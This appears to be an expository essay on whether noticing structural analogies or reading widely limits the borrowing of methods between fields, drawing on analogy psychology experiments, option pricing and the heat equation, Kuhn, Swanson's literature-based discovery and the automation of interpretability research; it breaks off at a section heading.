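# Whether recognizing structural fit, rather than breadth of reading, limits the borrowing of methods between fields

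## What borrowing a method from another field involves

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Researchers found many of its methods in other fields, including neuroscience, statistics and signal processing. AI systems may have to do the same if they are to carry out interpretability research, and what would limit them is an open question. Language models have already read widely, but this may or may not enable them to see that two distant problems share a structure. The answer affects how soon interpretability research could be automated.

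A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the last. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Developers design the training process that sets the network's internal parameters, but they do not write the resulting procedure and usually do not know what it is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only afterwards. To reverse-engineer a network, researchers break it into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test those hypotheses.

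Interpretability research often borrows ideas from other fields. Early studies of single artificial neurons followed the neuron doctrine of neuroscience, which treats the nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system. Researchers now use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, to divide credit for a model's output among its inputs. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, are a more recent example.

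### Five steps

Borrowing a method means taking it from a problem in one field, the source, and using it on a problem in another, the target. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, had language models look for such pairs of problems. In one pair, the target is an implant that releases an anticancer drug into the body, and the source is a leaking underground storage tank. Environmental engineers already have software that simulates how a chemical spreads from a point through soil and groundwater.

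Somebody who wants to carry that software over has to do five things:

1. Know that the software exists and roughly what it does.
2. Notice it, which means bringing it to mind while thinking about implants, when nobody has pointed to it.
3. Judge whether it fits. Does a drug in tissue behave like a chemical in an aquifer in the respects that the simulation depends on?
4. Adapt it, for instance by putting properties of tissue where the software expects the porosity of rock.
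5. Test the result against measured drug concentrations.

Psychologists make some of the same distinctions. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) separates three processes: retrieving an old case from memory, mapping between the old case and the new one, and evaluating what the mapping suggests.

"Recognizing structural fit" is a phrase that covers both noticing and judging, and the two can come apart. In a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino that Gentner describes, people who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park* read new scenarios with a parallel plot and had to come up with a persuasive analogy. When the scenario also looked like the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film. When only the underlying relations matched, 30% did. Everyone knew the films, so knowledge was not the problem; the useful case often just failed to come to mind. (Expertise helps here. People who know a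 domain well get better at recalling cases that match in their relations alone.)

Borrowing a method can also go wrong when a source comes to mind but does not fit. *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (Gentner, 1980) gives the example of people who were misled by thinking about chemical processes in terms of life processes such as putrefaction.

### Structural fit and surface similarity

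Structure-mapping theory is the usual way to make "fit" precise. Gentner (1983) proposed it in *Structure-Mapping* to explain how people interpret analogies. The theory describes a situation as a set of objects with attributes and relations. An attribute concerns one object (the tank is large), while a relation connects two or more (the tank releases the chemical).

An analogy then needs a mapping, M, that gives objects in the target their counterparts in the source. Here M(implant) = tank, M(drug) = chemical and M(healthy tissue) = protected groundwater. Gentner draws the arrow from source to target. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, draw it from target to source, which suits a researcher who starts with a problem and goes looking for a method. Now take each relation that holds in the target, swap every object for its counterpart, and check whether the new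 statement is true in the source. "The implant releases the drug" becomes "the tank releases the chemical", which is true, so M preserves that relation. Written out, the preserved relations are

S = { r(o₁, …, oₖ) in R(target) such that r(M(o₁), …, M(oₖ)) is in R(source) }

where R stands for the relations that hold in each problem. Attributes drop out. It does not matter that the tank is large and the implant is small.

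Jung and colleagues call two problems analogous if the mapping M between them pairs at least two objects and preserves at least one relation. This requirement is easy to meet. Their example pairs the first paper on diffusion models, which learn to generate data by gradually turning a complicated probability distribution into a simple one, with a physics paper on moving a system from one equilibrium state to another. The only relation they list is "converts", which also describes many other processes. They compensate with a separate condition that the source's contribution, carried across the analogy, must be usable on the target problem.

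According to Gentner, people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a larger connected system, especially a causal one. She calls this systematicity. When physicists compared the atom to the solar system, they carried over "more massive than" because the sun's greater mass is part of why the planets orbit it and not the reverse. They didn't carry over "hotter than", which is also true of the sun and a planet, because the orbits don't depend on temperature.

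A source has structural fit when the relations that make the method work there also hold among the corresponding parts of the target. Surface similarity is likeness of topic, vocabulary or appearance, and it can exist without structural fit. A sunflower, to use Gentner's example, looks like the sun, but knowing astronomy doesn't help in growing sunflowers. In everyday life the two kinds of similarity tend to occur together, so a surface match often comes with a useful structural one, but this doesn't help with borrowing between distant fields. Gentner's 1983 paper suggested that the easiest matches to find may be the least useful for working out causes, because searching by objects finds near neighbours, and a distant analogy shares no objects to search by.

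A list of shared relations can also leave out the one the method depends on. Another analogy from Shen and colleagues pairs sources of electrical activity in the brain with earthquakes, brain tissue with the earth's crust and mantle, and electrical signals with seismic waves. The analogy led to a method that locates earthquakes from small differences in how long their waves take to reach the same stations. But standard models of scalp recordings treat the brain's electric fields as reaching every sensor at practically the same instant, so the method in its original form would have very little timing difference to use.

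### An example: option prices and heat

A well-known case from finance has the advantage that one can write the whole correspondence down. A call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed "strike" price on a fixed date. *The Physics of Option Pricing*, a lecture from the London School of Economics, compares selling one to taking out insurance: the seller collects a fee now and gives up some of the gain if the share rises. What should the fee be? In the early 1970s Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton found an answer that does not depend on anybody's appetite for risk. In the form that the Tübingen lecture notes *Mathematical Finance and Numeric* give, the option's value V obeys

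∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² + rS ∂V/∂S − rV = 0

Here S is the share price, t is time, r is the interest rate on a riskless loan, and σ is the volatility, a measure of how much the share price fluctuates. On the expiry date T, the option is worth S − K if S is above the strike price K, and nothing otherwise.

The heat equation, ∂u/∂τ = ∂²u/∂x², is much older. It describes the temperature u at position x along a rod after time τ. The temperature changes fastest where its profile curves most sharply. Three substitutions turn the first equation into the second. The first, x = ln(S/K), removes the factors of S. The second, τ = σ²(T − t)/2, measures time backwards from expiry, the only date on which the option's value is known for any given share price. The third is V = K·exp(αx + βτ)·u, where k = 2r/σ², α = −(k − 1)/2 and β = −(k + 1)²/4. It removes the terms containing the interest rate, which leaves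 the heat equation.

| Option pricing (target) | Heat in a rod (source) |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the share price relative to the strike | Position along the rod |
| Time left until expiry, times σ²/2 | Time elapsed |
| Option value, after rescaling | Temperature |
| Payoff at expiry, after rescaling | Temperature profile at the start |

The borrowing preserves the relation between curvature and rate of change, so everything mathematicians know about solving the heat equation applies to the pricing problem. The two problems share an equation because the heat equation also describes how probability spreads out when a particle moves at random, and the pricing model assumes that the logarithm of the share price moves in the same way.

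According to MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003), Black spent "many, many days" trying to solve the equation and failed, and later explained that he had not known the standard methods. Yet MacTutor's *Fischer Black* lists a bachelor's degree in physics and a doctorate in applied mathematics, so he had very probably met the heat equation. Even with Black's own account, it is hard to tell whether he didn't know the method or didn't notice that it applied. He and Scholes eventually got their formula by instead altering an older one for the expected value of a warrant, a close relative of the option, and then checking that the result satisfied the equation.

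### Validity conditions

The substitutions above treat σ as a constant. In terms of the rod, the material must be the same along its whole length and must not change over time. A constant σ is a validity condition, an assumption that must hold in the target for the borrowed method's results to mean what they meant in the source.

A violation of the constant-volatility assumption is easy to repair if volatility changes on a schedule known in advance, because one can add up the variance over the option's remaining life. If volatility depends on the share price, the problem resembles heat flow in a rod whose material varies from place to place, and the plain heat equation no longer applies in general. If volatility is itself random, trading in the share alone cannot cancel the option's risk, so the argument behind the pricing equation fails.

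For a one-year option to buy a £100 share at £100, with an interest rate of zero and volatility of 20%, the formula gives a price of £7.97. If volatility doubles to 40% halfway through the year, the price with the correct variance is £12.56, so a seller who assumed 20% throughout has charged over a third too little. The formula still gives an exact price, and nothing in the calculation looks wrong.

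Anyone can check the model against real markets by running the formula backwards, from an option's market price to the volatility that would produce it. If the model is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should give the same volatility. MacKenzie reports that prices on the new Chicago options exchange fitted the model poorly at first but very well by the later 1970s. The fit improved partly because traders used the model to find mispriced options, and their trades pushed prices towards it. After the crash of 19 October 1987 the fit got worse again, and options at different strike prices began to imply different volatilities, which traders call the volatility skew. On the model's assumptions, the fall in stock index futures on the day of the crash had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. In a review of the pricing model, Bergam and Kolarov (2024) make the related criticism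 that it cannot account for "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme moves are much more common than in a bell curve.

MacKenzie thinks the skew is too large to come from the broken assumption alone and may partly reflect the market's defence against another crash. The earlier good fit is only partly evidence for the model, because the model's users helped to produce it. Interpretability researchers cannot count on that kind of help, because their theories about a trained network do not change it.

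### Three views of what limits borrowing

On the recognition view, the ability to recognize structural fit is what limits borrowing between fields, and reading more does not improve it. Recognizing fit may take hands-on knowledge of how a system behaves, gained by running experiments on it.

On the breadth view, reading widely is enough to find methods to borrow, so a model that has read nearly everything, including work in both the source and target fields, will find the matches early.

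The trial view holds that fast, inexpensive experiments can replace recognition. A system that can run them can try many methods on a problem and keep the ones that work, without needing to know beforehand why they would.

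## The view that recognizing structural fit is the scarce step

The argument for the recognition view goes like this:

1. People often know a method that would solve their problem and don't think of it.
2. To think of it, they have to represent the target by its relations, and not by its topic or vocabulary.
3. In a new experimental field, hands-on work supplies that representation.
4. So reading more does little to speed up borrowing.

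Psychologists have good evidence that people fail to apply solutions they already know. The evidence that hands-on work is the remedy is much weaker, and the conclusion about reading depends heavily on it.

### Knowing a solution and not thinking of it

Most of the evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A doctor cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour. High-intensity rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while low-intensity rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people find it; only two of Duncker's 42 subjects did, and both needed prompting.

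Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with much the same structure. A general wants to capture a dictator's fortress in the middle of a country. Roads lead to it from all sides, but the dictator has planted mines that small groups can pass safely and a large force would set off. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, and they all reach the fortress at the same time.

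In one experiment, 8% of the students who read no story came up with the converging-rays solution. Among those who read the story, could look back at it, and were told it might contain a hint, 76% did. So most students could apply the story's solution once they knew the story might be relevant.

In another experiment, students memorized three stories as a recall exercise and then tried the radiation problem. Only the story about the general was useful for solving it. Of the 12 students who read that one of the stories might help, 11 solved the problem (92%). They weren't told which story to use, or how. Of the 15 who got no hint, three solved it (20%), and two of those three gave incomplete answers and reported that they hadn't considered using the stories. The two groups remembered the general's story about equally well, recalling an average of 32 and 34 of its 43 propositions.

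Gick and Holyoak also tested whether people do better when they come across the right story while already stuck on the problem, as a researcher might come across the right paper. Twenty students worked on the puzzle for ten minutes, read and recalled the general's story, and then went back to the puzzle. Without a hint, 35% then solved it, compared with 41% of students who had read the story first, so having the problem in mind made no visible difference.

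Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, report that in this line of work about 10% of people solve the puzzle with no story, 30% with a story and 75% with a story and a hint. Subtracting the 10% who would solve it anyway leaves only about one person in five who notices the story's relevance without a hint.

These were students with no special training, who spent a few minutes on a puzzle they hadn't chosen. Researchers work on a problem for months, look things up and ask colleagues. The hint also did more than point out that something was relevant, because it cut the search down to three stories. Gick and Holyoak suspect that students may simply have tried each story in turn, and they doubt that this would work in everyday life, where almost anything a person remembers might be the useful analogy. Nobody hands a researcher a list of three methods,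 one of which works. (A computer can get through a much longer list than a person can, and the other two views both rely on this.)

So people new to a type of problem often miss solutions they know. It is less clear how often specialists do so when they are looking hard. Fischer Black's trouble with the option-pricing equation is at best an ambiguous example.

### Describing the target by its relations

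Holyoak and Koh propose that each feature of a new problem activates memories that share it, and that a memory comes to mind when it has accumulated enough activation. A useful story from a distant field shares few obvious features with the new problem, so other memories come to mind instead.

To test this, they wrote four versions of a story about a broken light bulb in a physics laboratory. In each, the staff repair the filament by aiming several weak beams at it from different directions. In two versions the beams are lasers, which resemble X-rays, and in two they are ultrasound. The reason for using weak beams also varies. Either a strong beam would break the glass, as strong rays would destroy healthy tissue, or no single machine is strong enough. Students read one version and then tried the radiation problem. Without a hint, these percentages solved it:

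| Reason for using weak beams | Laser | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| A strong beam would break the glass | 69% | 38% |
| No machine is strong enough | 33% | 13% |

After a hint, the type of beam no longer made much difference. By then, 68% of the students with a laser story had solved the puzzle, compared with 64% of those with an ultrasound story. The reason for using weak beams still mattered, since 78% solved the puzzle when the story gave the same reason as the puzzle and 54% when it gave a different one. Surface similarity helped students notice that the story was relevant but not apply it, while shared relations helped with both.

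Premise (2) is therefore too strong, because a surface feature can sometimes be enough to remind someone of a relevant solution. In another experiment, Holyoak and Koh tested students whose psychology textbook explained Duncker's puzzle. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, 81% of them solved the light bulb problem without a hint, compared with 10% of students from sections with other textbooks. X-rays and lasers are similar enough for one to bring the other to mind. Distant fields usually lack such similarities, although interpretability and neuroscience share the word "neuron", which may be one reason neuroscience was an early source of methods.

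A small change of wording provides better evidence for the premise. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) had students read two stories with converging forces and describe what the stories had in common. The students then did an unrelated task and got the radiation problem half an hour or a week later. Hardly anyone solved it without a hint, even among those who had written down a relevant relation, such as forces arriving from several sides. In the next experiment, the problem included the requirement that the rays reach the tumour "all at once". Of the 15 students who had written down a relevant relation, 6 solved it without a hint, compared with 1 of the 18 who had not. The groups were too small for the exact rates to mean much, but people seem to need a relational description of both the old problem and the new one. Psychologists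 who later adapted the task found that comparing two unsolved problems also helped people recall a single story they had read before, while solving the two problems separately did not.

People who fail to notice a structural match may still be able to judge one. In other experiments, people read new stories and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. They recalled many more surface matches than structural ones. But when they later rated how well conclusions from one story would apply to the other, they rated the structural matches higher. This evidence suggests that noticing is the scarcer ability, at least when the stories are short and simple.

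Judging can fail as well. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students read a version of the story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Of these students, 80% proposed some kind of operation on the patient, compared with 50% of those who read no story, even though the problem rules out operating. The count includes ideas that students later rejected, so it probably overstates how much the story misled them.

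### Learning to see one problem as another

In the rewording experiment, the people who wrote the helpful sentence already knew the answer, but researchers with an unsolved problem have nobody to write such a sentence for them. On the recognition view, they learn which relations matter by working with the system.

The usual philosophical support for this view is Thomas Kuhn's idea of an exemplar, a solved problem that scientists use as a model for new ones. Kuhn develops the idea in the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He also wonders whether painters model paintings on other paintings instead of following abstract rules of style. In *Kuhn 9*, the blogger koganbot (2009) quotes Kuhn's main example from the history of physics, which runs from Galileo to Christiaan Huygens to Daniel Bernoulli.

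Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on a second slope of any angle. He learned to see a pendulum with a very small bob as the same situation. In modern notation, a body that falls through a height h reaches a speed v, where v² = 2gh and g is the acceleration due to gravity, and that speed is enough to carry it back up by h.

Huygens wanted to know how a solid object swings. Take a rod that hangs from one end. He imagined such a body as a collection of Galileo's small bobs, and then imagined releasing the bonds between them in mid-swing. Each bob would rise to its own height, but their common centre of gravity would rise exactly as far as it had fallen. If the rod turns at angular speed ω at the bottom of its swing, a bob of mass mᵢ at distance rᵢ from the pivot moves at speed ωrᵢ and can rise by ω²rᵢ²/2g. For a rod of mass M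 whose centre of gravity has fallen by H,

Σ mᵢω²rᵢ²/2g = MH

For a uniform rod of length ℓ that has swung down through an angle θ, Σmᵢrᵢ² = Mℓ²/3 and H = (ℓ/2)(1 − cos θ), which gives ω² = 3g(1 − cos θ)/ℓ. A bob on a string of length L has ω² = 2g(1 − cos θ)/L. The two values of ω² are equal when L = 2ℓ/3, so the rod swings at the same rate as a bob on a string two-thirds as long.

Bernoulli then found a way to treat water running out of a tank as another pendulum of this kind. In a short interval, a small mass m of water leaves through a hole at depth h, and the surface sinks a little. The effect is the same as if m had dropped from the surface to the hole. Suppose each particle of water then flies upward separately. In a wide tank only the escaping water moves at any real speed, and at speed v it can rise by v²/2g. The rise must balance the fall, so mv²/2g = mh, and the water leaves at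 a speed of √(2gh). Bernoulli borrowed from the pendulum only the relation between how far the centre of gravity falls and how far it could rise.

Kuhn thought that a written statement of this principle helps someone very little if they haven't seen it applied to several problems. Jed Buchwald, a historian who studied under him, similarly writes in *Thomas Kuhn* that the deepest elements of a scientific practice are the least obvious, and that people have to learn them by comparing instances.

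All of this fits the psychology experiments well, but it is little evidence that the practice has to be experimental. Huygens and Bernoulli made their steps by imagining things. In an earlier essay that koganbot also quotes, Kuhn describes students solving their exercises "either with a pencil and paper or in the laboratory". Max Planck, another of the blog's examples, modelled his derivation of a law for the radiation of hot bodies on Ludwig Boltzmann's treatment of gases, and both were theoretical work. Kuhn's cases show that scientists can learn to see one problem as another, but because he picked successes, they don't show how often scientists fail to.

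### Whether the knowledge can be written down

There is a further gap between premises (3) and (4). Even if only experiments can reveal which relations hold inside a neural network, one team could run them and publish a description for everybody else to read. Reading would be of little use only if the description failed to convey something important.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no laboratory got one to work from written sources alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who had built a working laser, and contact with go-betweens who hadn't built one was not enough. The builders couldn't have written down every detail that mattered, because they did not always know which ones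 did.

But these laboratories already knew what they wanted to build. They didn't have to notice that a laser design from one field would solve a problem in another, or judge whether it fitted. They lacked the skill to make a chosen device work, which belongs to the adapting and testing steps of borrowing. The missing knowledge was also about the method, while premise (3) is about the target. Collins's study bears on recognition more indirectly, through validity conditions. If a method's inventors rely on a condition they have never put into words, somebody who has only read their papers cannot check whether it holds in a new setting. Experience would then be needed to judge whether the method fits, though still not to notice that it might.

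Neel Nanda, who has led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also favours hands-on work. In a series of posts in 2025, he discussed "research taste", the judgement behind open-ended decisions such as which problem to work on or which odd result to follow up. He thinks people acquire it slowly because a single decision may take months to prove right or wrong, and a researcher makes only so many of them. He advises newcomers to spend no more than about a month on the basics before they start small projects and learn the rest by doing.

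This is a teacher's advice to human beginners, and nobody has measured how well it works compared with reading for longer. Taste also covers much more than spotting a useful method from another field. Nanda recommends learning from a mentor too, for instance by predicting what the mentor will say and then asking why the prediction was wrong. If that works, students can acquire at least some taste through conversation, without repeating all of the mentor's experiments.

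### What scientists do in their own laboratories

Kevin Dunbar, a psychologist, spent about a year observing four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States. In *How Scientists Think* (1997), he reports that analogies came up all the time, unlike in Gick and Holyoak's experiments. He counted 99 in 16 laboratory meetings, but only two came from outside biology. The rest linked an experiment to earlier work on the same organism or a different one. When scientists did use distant analogies, it was mostly to explain something to other people.

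Distant analogies may be rare in meetings because they are hard to find or because biologists seldom need them. Watching meetings cannot settle which, because an observer cannot count the analogies that nobody thought of. Molecular biologists can draw on a huge stock of related experiments, and a nearby source is more likely to fit than a remote one. Early interpretability researchers had no such stock. As their field builds one, they may need to borrow from other fields less often, which would make the question of what limits borrowing somewhat less important.

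Dunbar also describes two laboratories that both had problems with proteins sticking to a filter at about the same time. In one, people with varied backgrounds came up with similar cases and solved the problem during a meeting. The members of the other had all worked on the bacterium *E. coli*, and they needed weeks of experiments. Breadth clearly helped, but these scientists had gained it through years of practical work, so a supporter of the recognition view can also claim the case. This is only one episode, and the laboratories surely differed in other ways.

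In later work with Isabelle Blanchette, Dunbar asked people to make up analogies for a political argument about cutting a government deficit. Most of the analogies came from topics far from politics and finance, so people can find distant analogies quite easily under some conditions. But an arguer has an easier task than a researcher, because many comparisons might make a point about debt, while a researcher needs one that supplies a working method. And in the *Jurassic Park* experiment, which also asked for persuasive analogies, most people missed the purely structural match.

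### How much more reading helps

Reading more can still help even if noticing is rare. If the chance that somebody notices a fitting source they know is roughly one in five, a person who knows five such sources, and notices each independently, will think of at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten sources the figure is 89%. But if only one source fits, further reading after that one adds only distraction.

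Irrelevant material may distract people from a useful analogy. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 43% of the students who read only the useful story solved the radiation problem without a hint, compared with 20% of those who had also memorized two useless stories. The groups were small, and a difference of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

What people do with their reading seems to matter more than how much of it they do. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, found that adding a written statement of the principle, or a diagram of it, to a single story did little for students. Comparing two stories did help. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison of examples during learning the best-established way to get people to transfer relations. Catrambone and Holyoak tested how far the benefit goes, and these are the percentages of their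 students who found the converging rays:

| What students did | Without a hint | In total, including after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Read two stories without comparing them | 16% | 74% |
| Compared two stories | 47% | 68% |
| Compared two stories, then spent half an hour on another task | 11% | 71% |
| Compared two stories, then got the puzzle a week later | 7% | 47% |
| Compared three stories with detailed questions, then got a reworded puzzle a week later | 74% | 91% |

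Without a hint, students who read two useful stories without comparing them did no better than students who read only one (16% against 25% solved the puzzle). Including those who solved it after a hint, the totals were 74% and 30%, so the second story helped students use the solution but not notice it. An ordinary comparison did help with noticing, but the benefit disappeared as soon as the students moved on to something else, which suggests that general reading may not help in a different setting. The last row is a problem for the recognition view, however, because those students ran no experiments and only worked through three examples on paper, with questions that directed them to the goal, the obstacle and the method. A week later, most of them recognized a new case on their own.

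Within that last group, 11 students only read the third example, and 12 tried to solve it first. Later, 64% of those who only read it solved the radiation problem without a hint, compared with 83% of those who tried to solve it. With so few students, this difference could be chance or a real advantage for practice. In the 1980 experiments, one comparison favored reading. Some students had to devise their own plan for the general, and 22 of 45 suggested splitting the army. Only 41% of those 22 then solved the radiation problem, compared with 76% of students who had read the general's solution. Both groups knew that the first problem might help with the second. The students who devised their own plans had usually proposed several, and the less useful ones may have interfered.

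There are reasons to think that practice does help in the longer run. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe the hypothesis that each successful transfer leaves the solver with an abstract description of that class of problems, which makes the next transfer easier. Still, solving a puzzle on paper differs from running experiments on a neural network, and none of these studies compares reading about an unfamiliar system with experimenting on it, which is the comparison needed to support premise (3).

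One can accept that noticing is scarce and still reject the claim about hands-on work. If people mainly fail to think of the right method, a colleague or a computer program that suggests a few candidates would remove most of the difficulty, as the hint did for the students. If researchers need experiments to learn which relations hold in the target, a list of candidates will help them much less, because they won't yet know what to check the candidates against.

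## The view that broad reading finds the fits early

In the radiation experiments, the students who failed to use the general's story had all just read it. Scientists, however, have often never opened the journal containing the paper that would help them. On the breadth view, this is the usual reason good matches go unseen. Neither a specialist who knows only the source field nor one who knows only the target field can notice the match, but a language model has been trained on both literatures.

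Specialists have little choice about reading narrowly. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to study for longer or settle for a narrower specialty. He found that US inventors were becoming older at their first patent, more specialized, and more likely to work in large teams. A team knows more than any one of its members, but the members still have to tell each other what is relevant.

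In *The promise of polymath LLMs*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson, another economist, makes a similar argument based on his own career. He says most of his contributions apply what people already know in one area to another. Somebody who knows N fields can look for matches in N(N − 1)/2 pairs of fields, so each new field adds more pairs than the last. If science had 100 fields, it would have 4,950 pairs, and a scientist who knew three fields would cover three of them. Hanson suggests having language models go through pairs of distant fields, look for contradictions between them, adopt whatever view resolves each contradiction, and repeat. He admits that current models may not reason well enough for this.

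The number of pairs overstates the advantage for a single field like interpretability. It has only 99 other fields to borrow from, and a few dozen researchers with different backgrounds could together cover many of those, though not every method in each.

Hanson also thinks that academics resist corrections from other disciplines and seldom reward people who work between two. If he is right, some matches go unused even after somebody notices them, and more reading won't help with those. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that most people who carry an idea between fields know only its public version, without the validity conditions that experts keep in mind. A model has an advantage because it has also read the experts' papers, but it can learn only the conditions that somebody wrote down.

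### Undiscovered public knowledge

The best evidence for the breadth view comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist who began publishing medical hypotheses in 1986. He looked for "undiscovered public knowledge", which *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields don't know of each other. For example, one literature links A to B and another links B to C, but no paper links A to C.

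His first case concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten sharply in the cold. The reasoning went like this:

1. Papers on Raynaud's (C) reported that patients tend to have viscous blood, platelets that clump easily, and red blood cells that don't bend well (B).
2. Papers on fish oil (A) reported that it makes blood less viscous, reduces clumping, and makes red cells more flexible.
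3. Hardly any paper in either group cited the other, and nobody had suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil. Swanson did.

According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he worked by hand from paper titles. Viscous blood could be a side effect of Raynaud's rather than a cause of the symptoms, so the conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the first two steps, and somebody had to test it.

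Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil in a controlled trial with 32 patients. In a 1988 letter, Swanson quotes their conclusion that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay the tightening of their blood vessels. In their full report, published in 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah limit the benefit to patients whose Raynaud's has no underlying disease. At one or more later visits, the researchers could not trigger an attack in 5 of 11 such patients who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. The trial was small, and few people followed it up. A search about 15 years later found only five papers on the subject: three about text mining, the Albany trial, and one that found no significant effect in a related condition.

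In 1988 Swanson connected magnesium with migraine, this time through eleven intermediate links. One was that magnesium blocks calcium channels, and doctors already used calcium channel blockers to prevent migraine. Another was that magnesium can suppress spreading depression, a slow wave of disturbed brain activity that researchers suspected of playing a part in migraine attacks. Two placebo-controlled trials from 1996 had conflicting results. *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* reports that, in a trial of 81 patients, attacks became 42% less frequent on magnesium and 16% less frequent on placebo. *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* reports no benefit in 69 patients. Swanson had never treated a patient, yet his method produced one hypothesis with modest support and another with mixed support.

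Swanson's case is a problem for the recognition view because he had no hands-on familiarity with Raynaud's or with fish oil. The written results of other people's experiments were enough for him to see the connection.

But he was linking two literatures on the same subject, human blood, rather than borrowing a method. Both used terms like "blood viscosity", so a search for the shared term could lead from one to the other. The literatures on option prices and heat flow share an equation, but an options trader could search for every word in a typical pricing problem without finding anything on heat flow.

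It is also unclear how much Swanson's method involved noticing connections. *EpiphaNet* describes him starting with Raynaud's, moving on to the literature on blood, and arriving at fish oil, a process called open discovery. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects that two topics are related and looks for an intermediate topic that connects them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) says that Swanson did not use the open method in either case. If so, his successes show that reading can support a hunch more than they show where the hunch came from.

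### Too many candidates

Computers can follow A–B–C links much faster than Swanson could, but they find too many. The 2004 study processed 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, and recorded which of 112,805 terms appeared together. Fewer than 0.2% of the roughly 6.4 billion possible pairs had ever appeared in the same record, and most of the rest have no meaningful connection.

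When the program ranked terms by how many intermediate links they shared with each disease, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A score that gave extra weight to informative links ranked them lower, at 1,512th and 458th. A researcher who checked one candidate a day would have needed almost three years to reach fish oil on the first list.

This wasn't a fair test of whether the program could have beaten Swanson, because its records ran to 2003 and its lists included already known links. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a later program that used only records from before 1988. Some versions ranked magnesium first for migraine, while earlier programs by other researchers had ranked it between 5th and 12th. However, the designers of all these programs knew that magnesium was the answer, which makes it much easier to build a filter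 that lets magnesium through.

Language models can assess whether the claims in different papers fit together, as well as count shared terms. The breadth view depends on models doing this well, because reading everything makes possible fits easier to notice but also leaves more of them to judge.

### Outsiders who solve other people's problems

*Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), a large study by Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani, suggests that people from distant fields are unusually good at supplying solutions. It examined 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and they solved about 30% of the problems, including many that the companies' own laboratories had failed to solve. Among people who sent in solutions, those who rated the problem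 as further from their own field were more likely to have won.

This looks like strong support for breadth, since the solution often already existed and the company hadn't found the person who knew it. An earlier report on the same contests, *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (2007), found that nearly three-quarters of winners had based their entries at least partly on existing solutions.

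The comparison is limited to people who submitted solutions. On average, about 240 people looked at each problem in detail and about ten submitted anything. A chemist might try any chemistry problem, while a physicist would probably try only one that looked familiar. The outsiders in the comparison had therefore mostly noticed a possible match already, and we can't tell from the study how many others missed one. The companies had also written up their problems for strangers, which may have given solvers the kind of relational description that helped Catrambone and Holyoak's students.

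In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact and emerge with scientific outsiders from distant disciplines* (2023), Feng Shi and James Evans used tens of millions of papers and patents to build a model that predicts which keywords, and which cited journals, will appear together. They counted a paper as surprising if the model considered its combination of keywords or journals unlikely. Surprising papers were more likely to be among the 10% most cited. These papers came most often from scientists who published a solution for an audience in a distant field, and less often from individuals with varied careers or from mixed teams.

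The comparison with mixed teams fits poorly with the breadth view. If the benefit came from having both fields' knowledge in one place, a mixed team should do at least as well as a visitor. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a borrowed method worked, and a failed attempt to work in another field may never have produced a paper.

Both studies leave it unclear whether reading or practice helped the successful outsiders, who had read about their own fields but had also worked in them for years. They usually had little hands-on experience in the target field, which counts against the recognition view as described in the previous section. But their hands-on experience in the source field may have helped them see a familiar problem under unfamiliar vocabulary. A model that has only read about both fields has no hands-on experience in either.

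The same goes for a well-known story that Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos of 3Blue1Brown, tells in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026). The number theorist Hugh Montgomery was studying the spacing between zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. If u is the distance between two zeros, measured in average gaps, his formula was

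1 − (sin πu / πu)²

He mentioned it to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognized it from the theory of random matrices, which physicists use to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. Sanderson argues that a model with expert knowledge of both subjects shouldn't need two people to run into each other. But Dyson had helped develop random matrix theory, not just read about it.

### Patel's question

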